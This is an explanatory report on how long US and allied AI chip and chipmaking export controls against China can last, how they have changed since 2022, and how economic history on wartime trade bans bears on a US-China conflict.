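# How Long Chip and Compute Export Controls Last in a Great-Power Conflict, and How Markets Recover Afterwards

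## What the controls restrict and what it means for them to last

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some of the same equipment under their own laws. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules, which also cover Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The stated aim is to keep China from buying or making the chips that advanced AI runs on, and so to slow its military and commercial use of AI. Whether the rules could keep doing that through years of confrontation or a war, and how trade and prices would behave after they ended, depends first on what they cover.

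### From design software to the trained model

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software and fill large parts of each design with ready-made circuit blocks, called core IP, licensed from firms such as Britain's Arm. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration at each step of the chain, puts three firms' share of the EDA market at 74%. The trade news site Evertiq (2025) put the American share of design software and IP together at 68%. American control over this link has been intermittent. BIS told the software firms in May 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from Georgetown University's Emerging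 Technology Observatory, suggests that design may prove harder to control than machines in the longer term, because software and IP move more easily.

A factory then has to print the design onto silicon. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a wafer with light, and other machines deposit and etch the layers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns. American, Japanese and European Union firms together hold 91% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to Evertiq. America's allies have their own controls on this equipment. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, under American pressure, and since 2023 it has also controlled some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese factories probably still use more than 300 DUV machines. Engineers there make Huawei's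 Ascend AI chips with them by exposing each wafer several times, which raises costs and produces more rejects, as the Dutch news site IO+ reported in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Foundries are firms that make chips to other companies' designs. Akimitsu places 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, nearly all of it at one foundry, TSMC. The figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, so the share is probably a little lower today. The US foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced factory uses American machines, so the rule reaches almost all of them, including those in Taiwan. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020. Since November 2026, foundries and packaging firms have also needed a licence to hand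 over certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer is on an approved list or meets BIS's conditions, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

An AI chip is of little use without fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and BIS has controlled exports of the better grades to China since 2024. Packaging, which joins memory and logic into one unit, is even more concentrated. TSMC does about 90% of the kind that current AI chips need. BIS also controls the tools for packaging.

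What leaves the packaging line is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia sells about 86% of them. US rules sort accelerators mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out as

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation).

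Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion such operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. A chip falls under the strictest category of control if its TPP is 4,800 or above, or if its TPP is 1,600 or above and it has enough performance per square millimetre. BIS added the test of performance per square millimetre after Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just under the earlier limits.

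Most buyers of AI computing rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, which is known as remote access. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will give companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates that threshold to 758 H100s and points out that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States.

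The chain ends with the trained model. Anyone who holds its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) can copy them like any other file. BIS wrote a control for the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation containing it, and removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American controls now cover tools, memory, chips and some rented computing, but not trained models.

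China can also restrict chipmaking supplies, since it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

### Export control, embargo and blockade

All of these are export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale abroad of listed goods, software or technology, or require a licence for it. A control can target a good, a buyer or a use. BIS, for example, keeps an Entity List of foreign firms to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Because officials judge licence applications case by case, they can change a control's effect without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, from a presumption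 of denial for Chinese buyers to case-by-case review under conditions. The chip still needed a licence, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing its export cut the lead of the best Nvidia chip on the American market over the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, measured in TPP.

An embargo is a blunter measure. A government bans its own side's trade with another country, and its own merchants bear much of the cost. In December 1807, when Britain and France were both seizing neutral ships, the United States closed its ports to the warring powers' vessels and forbade American ships to leave. A blockade needs armed force, with warships or aircraft stopping traffic from reaching or leaving a territory, as the Royal Navy did off the French coast from 1793. Governments have not always used the words this way. Napoleon's Berlin Decree of 1806 declared the British Isles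 under blockade, but Britain controlled the seas, so the decree could only shut the Continent's own ports to British goods. That makes it an embargo, and Findlay and O'Rourke (2003), in *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000*, call the result a "self-blockade".

How long a restriction can last depends on whether it is an export control, an embargo or a blockade. Officials can undo an export control gradually by granting licences, without any public decision to end it. An embargo lasts until the government repeals it or its own traders stop obeying it. A blockade lasts as long as the fleet can stay in position, and it cuts off friends and enemies alike. A blockade of Taiwan would cut American buyers off from TSMC along with everyone else.

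### Three meanings of durability

The question of how long a restriction lasts can refer to any of three periods. Legal duration is how long the restriction stays in the rules. Effective duration is how long it keeps the good scarcer or more expensive for the target than it would otherwise be. Post-lifting recovery is how long prices and trade take to return towards their former path after the restriction ends.

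A ban's legal duration can be much longer than its effective duration. In a hypothetical case, country A bans the sale of an advanced chip to country B and keeps the ban for ten years. In the first year, hardly any chips get through. During the second, dealers in third countries learn to buy the chip and forward it to B, a practice called diversion. By the end of that year, anyone in B can buy one for slightly more than it costs in A. The ban's legal duration is ten years, but its effective duration is two.

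Now suppose A enforces the ban tightly and lifts it after three years. During those years, B's government pays for its own chip factories, and it then taxes A's chips for another twelve years to protect them. The ban's legal duration is three years and recovery takes twelve, so the ban raises prices for buyers in B for fifteen years.

Both patterns have rough precedents. Britain banned the export of machinery from 1774 to 1842, a legal duration of 68 years, but Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the restrictions on textile machinery as wholly unsuccessful in preventing rival industries from developing in the United States and continental Europe. That judgement concerns the final outcome and leaves open how many years the ban may have delayed those rivals, which is what effective duration would measure. The American embargo of 1807, by contrast, lasted little more than a year, but manufacturers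 in states such as Pennsylvania grew under its protection, and Findlay and O'Rourke trace to them a protectionist lobby that shaped American tariff politics for decades.

A restriction can also take effect late. IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new machines would therefore be in force for some time before it affected either firm. A ban on servicing their existing machines would work sooner, because without ASML's maintenance their output of good chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Prices and trade also need not recover together. If buyers in B have come to prefer a chip made at home, lifting the ban may lower the price of A's chip within weeks but never restore its sales.

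### The price gap

Legal duration can be read off the rules. Effective duration is harder to see, and the volume of trade is a poor guide to it, because sales also rise and fall with incomes, harvests and fashions that have nothing to do with any ban. Findlay and O'Rourke therefore prefer the price gap, the difference in price of the same good between two markets. Suppose a good flows from market A to market B, and let T stand for the trade cost: everything a trader must pay or risk to move one unit, including freight, insurance, tariffs and the evasion of bans. Then

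price in B ≤ price in A + T.

If the price in B exceeded the price in A by more than T, a trader could buy in A, pay T, sell in B and keep the difference. This arbitrage pushes the price up in A and down in B until the excess profit is gone. Competition therefore keeps the gap close to T as long as goods are moving. When nothing moves, the gap can be anywhere below T.

A ban raises T, so an effective ban widens the price gap. In 1807 cotton cost 27.5% more in Liverpool than in Charleston, where much of it came from. In the last two months of the American embargo it cost 293.3% more. The two markets had become far less integrated, meaning that trade no longer kept their prices close together.

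The table applies the same reasoning to a chip. All of its prices are invented.

| | Ban in force | Price in A | Price in B | Gap | Gap as share of price in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | No | $30,000 | $31,500 | $1,500 | 5% |
| Year 1 | Yes | $30,000 | $54,000 | $24,000 | 80% |
| Year 2 | Yes | $28,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | 43% |
| Year 3 | Yes | $25,000 | $28,000 | $3,000 | 12% |

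Before the ban, the price gap of $1,500 covers freight, insurance and a dealer's margin. In the first year, the gap widens to $24,000 because a smuggler also needs a shell company, false papers and compensation for the risk of prison. If ordinary trade costs stay at $1,500, the ban accounts for the other $22,500. By the third year, the ban adds only $1,500 to those costs, although the law has not changed. Effective duration is how long the part of the gap caused by the ban stays well above zero.

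The third year can be read in two ways, however. Smuggling may have become cheap, or firms in B may have found a domestic chip they like just as much and stopped bidding for the foreign one, which would close the price gap without any smuggling. Only data on quantities can distinguish these explanations. A price gap can also remain after the ban that caused it ends. The US government takes 25% of the proceeds of licensed H200 sales to China, and on a $30,000 chip that fee could sustain a gap of up to $7,500 even under the most generous licensing.

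The size of the gap also does not measure the harm. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip (again an invented figure), a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to that cost. But a factory that could get no gallium would stop. For such inputs, a wide gap is good evidence that a restriction is holding but poor evidence of how much damage it does.

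Economic historians developed the method using goods like wheat, which suits it well. Wheat of one grade is much the same across ports and decades, and merchants traded it in open markets. The prices survive, often week by week, so historians can estimate trade costs from them. Shipping a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) from the Baltic to Britain cost between 30 and 50 shillings in 1810, during the Napoleonic Wars, and four and a half shillings in 1837.

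Chip prices are harder to track. Nvidia usually does not publish retail prices for its best data-centre products, and large customers negotiate their own terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips they studied out of their price comparisons because they lacked reliable prices. Even an accurate list price can hide a shortage, because a manufacturer that cannot meet demand may keep its price unchanged and make customers wait longer.

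The two markets may also be selling different goods. For a time the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could lawfully buy was the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, while American firms could buy the far stronger B300. Dividing TPP by price gives a rough comparison. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar bought 5.16 times as much TPP in a B300 as in an H20, and 2.57 times as much as in an H200. But TPP leaves out memory, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its TPP suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) also notes that accelerators lose value quickly as better generations replace them. A falling price in B may therefore reflect a newer chip elsewhere rather than a change in the ban.

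The most informative prices are on the black market. Deals there are few and secret, and the quotes that reach outsiders come from dealers with reasons to exaggerate. A quote may cover a bare chip, a whole server, or a server with a promise of repairs. A single black-market price is therefore weak evidence. A series of quotes for the same model from the same kind of seller, compared with open-market prices on the same dates, is much stronger evidence, because errors that stay constant from month to month don't affect the measured change in price.

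## How governments have kept, changed and dropped chip controls since 2022

The United States has continuously barred sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Almost everything else in the controls has changed, sometimes within weeks, including the performance limits, the buyers they cover and whether BIS enforces a rule it has published.

### The main rules and how long each one stood

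In the table below, most of the dates up to mid-2025 come from the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) is the source for the Affiliates Rule, and the terms for H200-class chips come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For rules still in force, the count runs to early December 2026.

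| Rule | What it did | How long it stood | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China Nvidia's A100 and H100 and advanced chipmaking tools | 12 months | Tightened |
| October 2023 | Caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits | 13 months | Tightened |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, packaging tools and 140 names on the Entity List | Memory controls in force after 24 months | Further rules in January 2025 |
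| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Set up worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries | 4 months until BIS disowned it, 22 until BIS removed it | Dropped, never enforced |
| H20 restriction, spring 2025 | Required a licence for the chip Nvidia had made for China after the 2023 rule | 2 to 4 months | Loosened |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Extended restrictions to any firm that listed companies own by half or more | 6 weeks | Suspended |
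| H200 licensing, January 2026 | Replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review | In force after nearly 11 months | No change yet |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that rent to Chinese firms | In force after 2 weeks | No change yet |

The dates of the restriction on H20 sales and their reopening are uncertain. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement in a securities filing in April 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's chronology puts the restriction in May and dates the reopening to July in one place and August in another.

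Through the end of 2024, BIS issued a major package of controls about once a year, and each tightened the one before, partly to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips. Since January 2025, changes have come more often, with some tightening the controls and others loosening them.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures and the least used. It exempted the United States and 18 partner countries from licensing, capped the computing power that companies could install in most other countries, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would replace the rule. For the next 18 months, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance. When BIS removed the rule in November 2026, it kept a licence exception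 for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Controls on the newest chips and on rented computing have widened, in line with the clear long-term trend that Morrison Foerster sees, but controls on chips as powerful as the H100 have loosened. After 39 months, these chips moved from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse nearly all licence applications, to case-by-case review. By then Nvidia was selling a much more powerful generation, called Blackwell. The policy can continue in this form indefinitely, with the ban on any particular chip ending after a few years.

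The January 2026 terms are still demanding. They cover chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and it may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Changes in the rules and changes in supply can therefore be many months apart, whether controls are being loosened or tightened.

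### What BIS can rewrite and what only Congress can

Most American regulators must publish a proposal, take comments and then wait before a rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from all three steps. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect six days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS (2022) cited an urgent need to counter China's actions. BIS used the same exemption in January 2026 to loosen the rules on the day of publication, and in November 2026 to extend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule one day before the rule was due to return. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS did not consider the public's comments on the rule before extending the suspension.

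BIS can sometimes relax controls without issuing a new rule. It stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule through a press announcement. Licences can have a similar effect for a single buyer. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC, both Entity List targets, between November 2020 and April 2021.

A statute takes longer to pass and is harder to repeal, since repeal needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. Four bills would write parts of chip policy into law.

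The AI Overwatch Act would originally have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Its sponsors have since added an outright ban. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one on the most advanced chips. The bill would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools before applying US controls directly to foreign toolmakers.

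These three bills are close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final version of the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and negotiators had not yet released its text. The White House had given technical advice on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

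The fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House and awaits a vote in the Senate. It would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority to regulate remote access without it, but issued a remote-access rule in November 2026 anyway. A later administration that wanted to withdraw the rule could cite BIS's earlier position as a reason.

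The new statutes would vary in durability because they leave officials different amounts of discretion. A ban of 18 months or more would take Blackwell chips out of trade talks for at least that long. The MATCH Act would leave more discretion. An earlier draft forbade companies such as ASML to service restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them do so with American permission, which a president who wanted better relations with Beijing could grant.

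### Industry lobbying

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. That month Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia led the campaign against it with White House support, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on the campaign.

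A company can also lose its influence suddenly. In November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US officials believed that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned, but returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back. Within two weeks of his return, three bills had passed the stage where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections helped, but the bills have sponsors in both parties and had been in preparation for months.

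The two defence bills suggest that Congress has wanted tighter controls than the White House for some time, and that Nvidia's lobbying had helped to block them. Two bills are a small sample, and the scandal was an unusual event, but the bills show that a control's survival can depend on matters unrelated to chips or China's military.

### Controls as a bargaining counter

The administration has also traded controls for other things it wanted. In 2025 it dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software in return for magnets, and it let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds. BIS also reportedly held back new controls during that year's tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some former officials objected that Washington had always refused to bargain over national-security rules. Taking a share of the proceeds may also be unlawful, because the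 US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences.

Bargaining can weaken enforcement without changing the rules. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

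China bargains mainly with its control of minerals, above all rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for that month's chip rules. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, and ten days later China greatly widened its rare-earth controls.

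Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth restrictions, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Older rules stayed in force, including Washington's main controls on chips and tools, Beijing's general licensing system and Beijing's separate ban on exports to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explained in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

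The two governments extended the one-year truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. They announced the extension in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, and both published it on 9 November. China separately extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January. Neither government has repealed what it suspended. The Affiliates Rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again, so exporters have to prepare for it even while it is suspended.

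The truce has been under strain since its extension began. American officials complained that China was not delivering the minerals and farm purchases it had promised. BIS issued the remote-access rule days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. China's commerce ministry said this broke the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ministry still extended its suspension of the minerals ban the following week. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Each side has so far added new measures without bringing back the suspended ones.

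### Whose leverage lasts longer

Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that the United States could hold out longer than China if both pushed their controls to the limit. A rare-earth cut-off does most of its damage at the start. Prices jump, governments subsidise new mines and refineries, and the next cut-off hurts less. After China's 2010 dispute with Japan, rare-earth prices rose tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by finding other suppliers and building permanent capacity. The ore is not scarce. The United States has about 1.8 million tonnes of reserves, and Australia and Brazil each report tens of millions. Western firms developed the main separation methods decades ago.

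Camba argues that chips are harder to replace because the technology keeps advancing while the target country tries to catch up. America and its allies dominate chipmaking equipment, and each new generation of chips leaves copies of older ones further behind. Export controls also keep Chinese engineers from learning through joint production, as they did when China caught up in telecommunications and electric cars.

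The best argument for rare earths as leverage is the time it would take to replace Chinese supply. The new Western plants that Camba lists would reach their planned capacity only in the early 2030s. He concedes heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer than most, because their chemistry is complex, their markets are small and China does nearly all the processing. American defence stockpiles would sustain selected production for several months, leaving years in which a full cut-off could stop factories. China's mineral controls have also worked as leverage already. The Business Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down in 2025, and Camba accepts that they won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

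Two of Camba's supporting arguments are weak. He argues that a Chinese export ban would hurt China's own magnet makers by raising prices inside China, and cites a rise of about 40% in the Chinese benchmark price of one rare-earth oxide in August 2025. But an export ban normally makes a good cheaper at home, because producers lose their foreign customers. Hoarding can raise the price for a while, as Camba says, but Chinese magnet makers would probably then pay less than their foreign rivals. China can also target its controls more precisely than he acknowledges, since licences let it supply a foreign carmaker and refuse an arms manufacturer.

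Camba also argues that Chinese purchases of weaker American chips pay for the research that keeps America ahead. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in the region from such chips in the three months to October 2026, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. This part of the argument fails if those sales end. His claim about the moving frontier doesn't depend on those sales and remains his strongest.

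Chips probably give more leverage than rare earths over a decade or more, but rare earths may give more over the next few years. If China cut off rare earths and American car plants closed within months, the US government might relax its chip controls long before they had their full effect on China.

The two measures that Washington openly traded for minerals in 2025, the design-software requirement and the Affiliates Rule, were each only five or six weeks old at the time. Washington kept the memory controls, although China reportedly asked for relief from them, and the ban on Blackwell chips. China has so far used minerals to win relief from new escalation, but not from the older core of the controls. Cutting off mineral supplies completely might win more, but China has not tried that.

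### What peacetime reversals predict about a war

This record is a reasonable guide to a long confrontation without fighting. It covers two presidents from different parties, and under both China went without the best chips while BIS kept revising the details of the controls. More bargains like the one in Busan are likely as long as each government has something to offer the other.

The reversals are poor evidence that Washington would loosen its controls during a war, because most of their causes would disappear or change. In 2025 the United States relaxed rules partly so that China would keep exporting minerals. In a war China would probably have stopped those exports already, so relaxing the rules would gain nothing unless it was part of a settlement. Nvidia would be unlikely to persuade politicians to let it sell chips to an enemy's data centres. The mineral shortage would matter more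 than in peacetime, because weapons factories also need magnets made from these minerals, but Washington would be more likely to ration the magnets and look for other suppliers than to relax its controls.

The existing legal powers would carry over to a great-power conflict. Section 1762 lets BIS close every open licence channel in a day. Enforcement takes much longer to build up, as the Megaspeed case shows, and much of it depends on other countries' police and customs officers.

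A government can cancel export licences when a war begins, but it also cannot recover the chips already delivered under them. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, China would have received more than six times as many as smugglers are estimated to have brought in during 2024. Camba cites that estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which puts the smuggled total at about 140,000 advanced chips, or 6 to 10% of China's AI computing capacity. The plausible range is from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

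## What states at war do with trade in strategic goods

Governments at war often let some trade with the enemy continue. Britain permitted some trade with Germany during the First World War until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice. India sold steel, iron and coal to Pakistan while the two countries fought in 1965. In *Trade in War* (2025), the political scientist Mariya Grinberg argues that governments allow such trade deliberately, and that they choose which goods to ban based largely on how long they expect the war to last.

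### The two conditions for a ban

A government at war wants to deny the enemy goods that would help it fight. It also wants income from trade to fund its own forces, both in this war and in later ones. No single rule for all trade can serve both aims, so governments decide product by product.

The military side of the decision turns on conversion time, which is how long the enemy needs to turn a product into military capability. Its parts, as Grinberg lists them, add up roughly to

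conversion time = wait while stocks last + transaction + transport + production + taxation.

Transaction time covers finding a seller and agreeing a contract. Transport time includes every trip between factories as well as the last one to the front. If the enemy's government gains money rather than goods, it also needs time to collect the taxes and buy weapons with them. Existing stocks add further delay, because an army that already has a month's gunpowder can't fight any better with another barrel until the month is over. Goods near the end of a supply chain become useful to an army sooner than goods near its start. Wheat becomes bread within a day, but a metal bolt takes about 22 months to become part of a finished F-35 fighter.

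The economic case for a ban depends on how much the government's own country would lose. If exporters can find other customers, or factories other suppliers, the country loses little more than the one-time cost of switching. If the enemy is the only source of an input, a ban can shut down an industry and end the taxes it pays. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg 2021) points out that neutral countries may also take over the lost market.

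Let c be the enemy's conversion time, L the expected length of the war, r the revenue a ban would cost and R the most revenue the government is willing to lose. The theory then reduces to

ban the product if c < L and r < R.

If either condition fails, the trade continues. A longer expected war raises L and a more threatening one raises R, so in both cases states ban more goods.

Governments at war care much more about how soon trade will help the enemy than about how much, because gains that arrive after the war can't change its outcome. For their own economies, they care more about the amount than the timing, since they can borrow to cover a delay but not a permanent loss. Two enemies can therefore want the same trade, one because it needs the input and the other because it expects the war to end before the input does any harm. Sometimes both need the trade. In the Crimean War of 1854–56,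 Britain could not replace Russian flax, hemp and tallow, Russia could not replace its British customers, and neither government stopped the sales.

This theory assumes that neutral countries can trade with both sides. Until the Declaration of Paris of 1856 gave neutral ships wide protection from seizure, a ban backed by a strong navy could cut the enemy off from the whole world. Afterwards, a ban by one country mostly moved business to neutrals. The theory also covers only what governments allow, and closed ports, sunk ships and lack of insurance usually push recorded trade between enemies far below that level.

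### British policy in the First World War

In 1911, British officials began planning trade policy for a war with Germany. The army's General Staff advised against counting on a war of less than six months, and the planners assumed a fairly short one. The Board of Trade warned that an export ban would only hand business to Germany's neutral neighbours, while the Admiralty wanted to cut Germany off from food and raw materials. The planning committee recommended banning raw material exports, but the Cabinet rejected the ban. Grinberg argues that it did so because a shortage of raw materials could not hurt Germany soon enough to matter in a short war.

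In August 1914 Britain had two short lists of restricted exports, which Grinberg reconstructs from official proclamations. Merchants could not export 34 kinds of goods at all, and could not send another 59 to countries bordering the enemy. The lists covered explosives, aircraft, uniforms and bandages, but not machine guns, which experts then thought useful only in a war of attrition. After the armies dug in, Britain banned exports of shovels in November 1914 and of machine guns in February 1915. By then the government expected at least another year of fighting, and the February list added 132 products, including metals, ores and chemicals.

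Expectations swung back and forth after that. The table compares them with the average number of new bans on trade with the enemy, as counted in Grinberg's 2021 article.

| Period | War that British leaders expected | New bans per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 1914 | Short | 27.0 |
| November 1914–February 1915 | Long | 20.8 |
| March–May 1915 | Short | 6.3 |
| June–October 1915 | Long | 30.0 |
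| November 1915–January 1916 | Short | 12.0 |
| February 1916–December 1917 | Long | 16.8 |

The first figure is high because it includes the opening lists. In the spring of 1915, Prime Minister Herbert Asquith thought victory in the Dardanelles would end the war by June. The campaign failed, and bans on animal feed and cotton goods followed. The lull the next winter came while the Allies were planning an offensive they expected to win the war in 1916.

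The order of the bans also fits the theory. On average, Britain took 287 days to ban a finished good, 371 for an intermediate good and 543 for a raw material. It took 694 days for substitutes, such as bakery tins from which the enemy could recover scarce metal. Britain banned exports of military saddles at the start of the war, saddle leather in October 1914 and metal harness fittings in July 1915. British firms could sell harness-making machines to the enemy until 18 December 1917, 40 months into the war.

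The revenue condition held for imports. Britain licensed purchases of German dyes, potash and hosiery needles because its industries needed them and could not get enough elsewhere. It withdrew the dye licences after March 1915. From August 1916 it allowed only the needles, which kept textile mills running, and occasional publications.

This evidence is open to some doubt. It covers only six periods, and the last two differ by fewer than five bans a month. Grinberg could not measure conversion times, so she used a product's place in the supply chain instead. Officials working through a long list might well have started with weapons and finished with bakery tins regardless of how long they expected the war to last. But that makes it harder to explain the swings of 1915, when the pace of new bans fell by more than two thirds in the spring and then rose almost fivefold in the summer.

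### Germany's dye sales to Russia

If the theory is right, bans should loosen when a government comes to expect a shorter war. Grinberg finds an example in the German dye industry, which dominated the world market and sold only 10 to 15% of its output at home. By mid-September 1914 Germany had banned dye exports, because some dyes could be used in explosives and others coloured uniforms. It later licensed sales to certain neutrals but limited them to three quarters of their pre-war demand, so they would have none to spare for Germany's enemies. German officials refused to supply materials to Sweden even when it promised not to resell them to Britain, because they thought the supplies would free Sweden's own materials for the British market.

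In early 1917 German leaders came to believe that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to surrender within six months. By the end of February they had agreed to sell dyes directly to Russia, which they were still fighting, at very high prices. The finance minister wanted the sales made as fast as possible. The timing supports the theory, but Germany was also desperately short of foreign currency, and it is unclear from this episode how much each motive mattered. Desperation may also have influenced the forecast, which had proved wrong by July.

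### A war between the United States and China

Grinberg (2026), in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, expects the United States and China to keep trading if they fight each other. Both have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, so each would try to keep the war short and limited, which keeps L and R low. Much of their trade is in intermediate goods, which take time to convert and are hard to replace, so c and r are high. She suggests that China might keep selling battery-grade graphite to American carmakers, and the United States might keep selling catalysts to Chinese chemical plants. She concludes that separating the two economies in peacetime would cost a great deal and add little security.

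The weakest step in Grinberg's argument is the assumption that the war would be short. Russia has nuclear weapons, but its invasion of Ukraine had lasted nearly four years when she published her argument. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Grinberg also accepts that a war between the United States and China could drag on without threatening either country's survival, and she expects trade to continue even then because key industries would need it. But India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought a short, limited war at Kargil in 1999, and by her own account they cut off trade at once.

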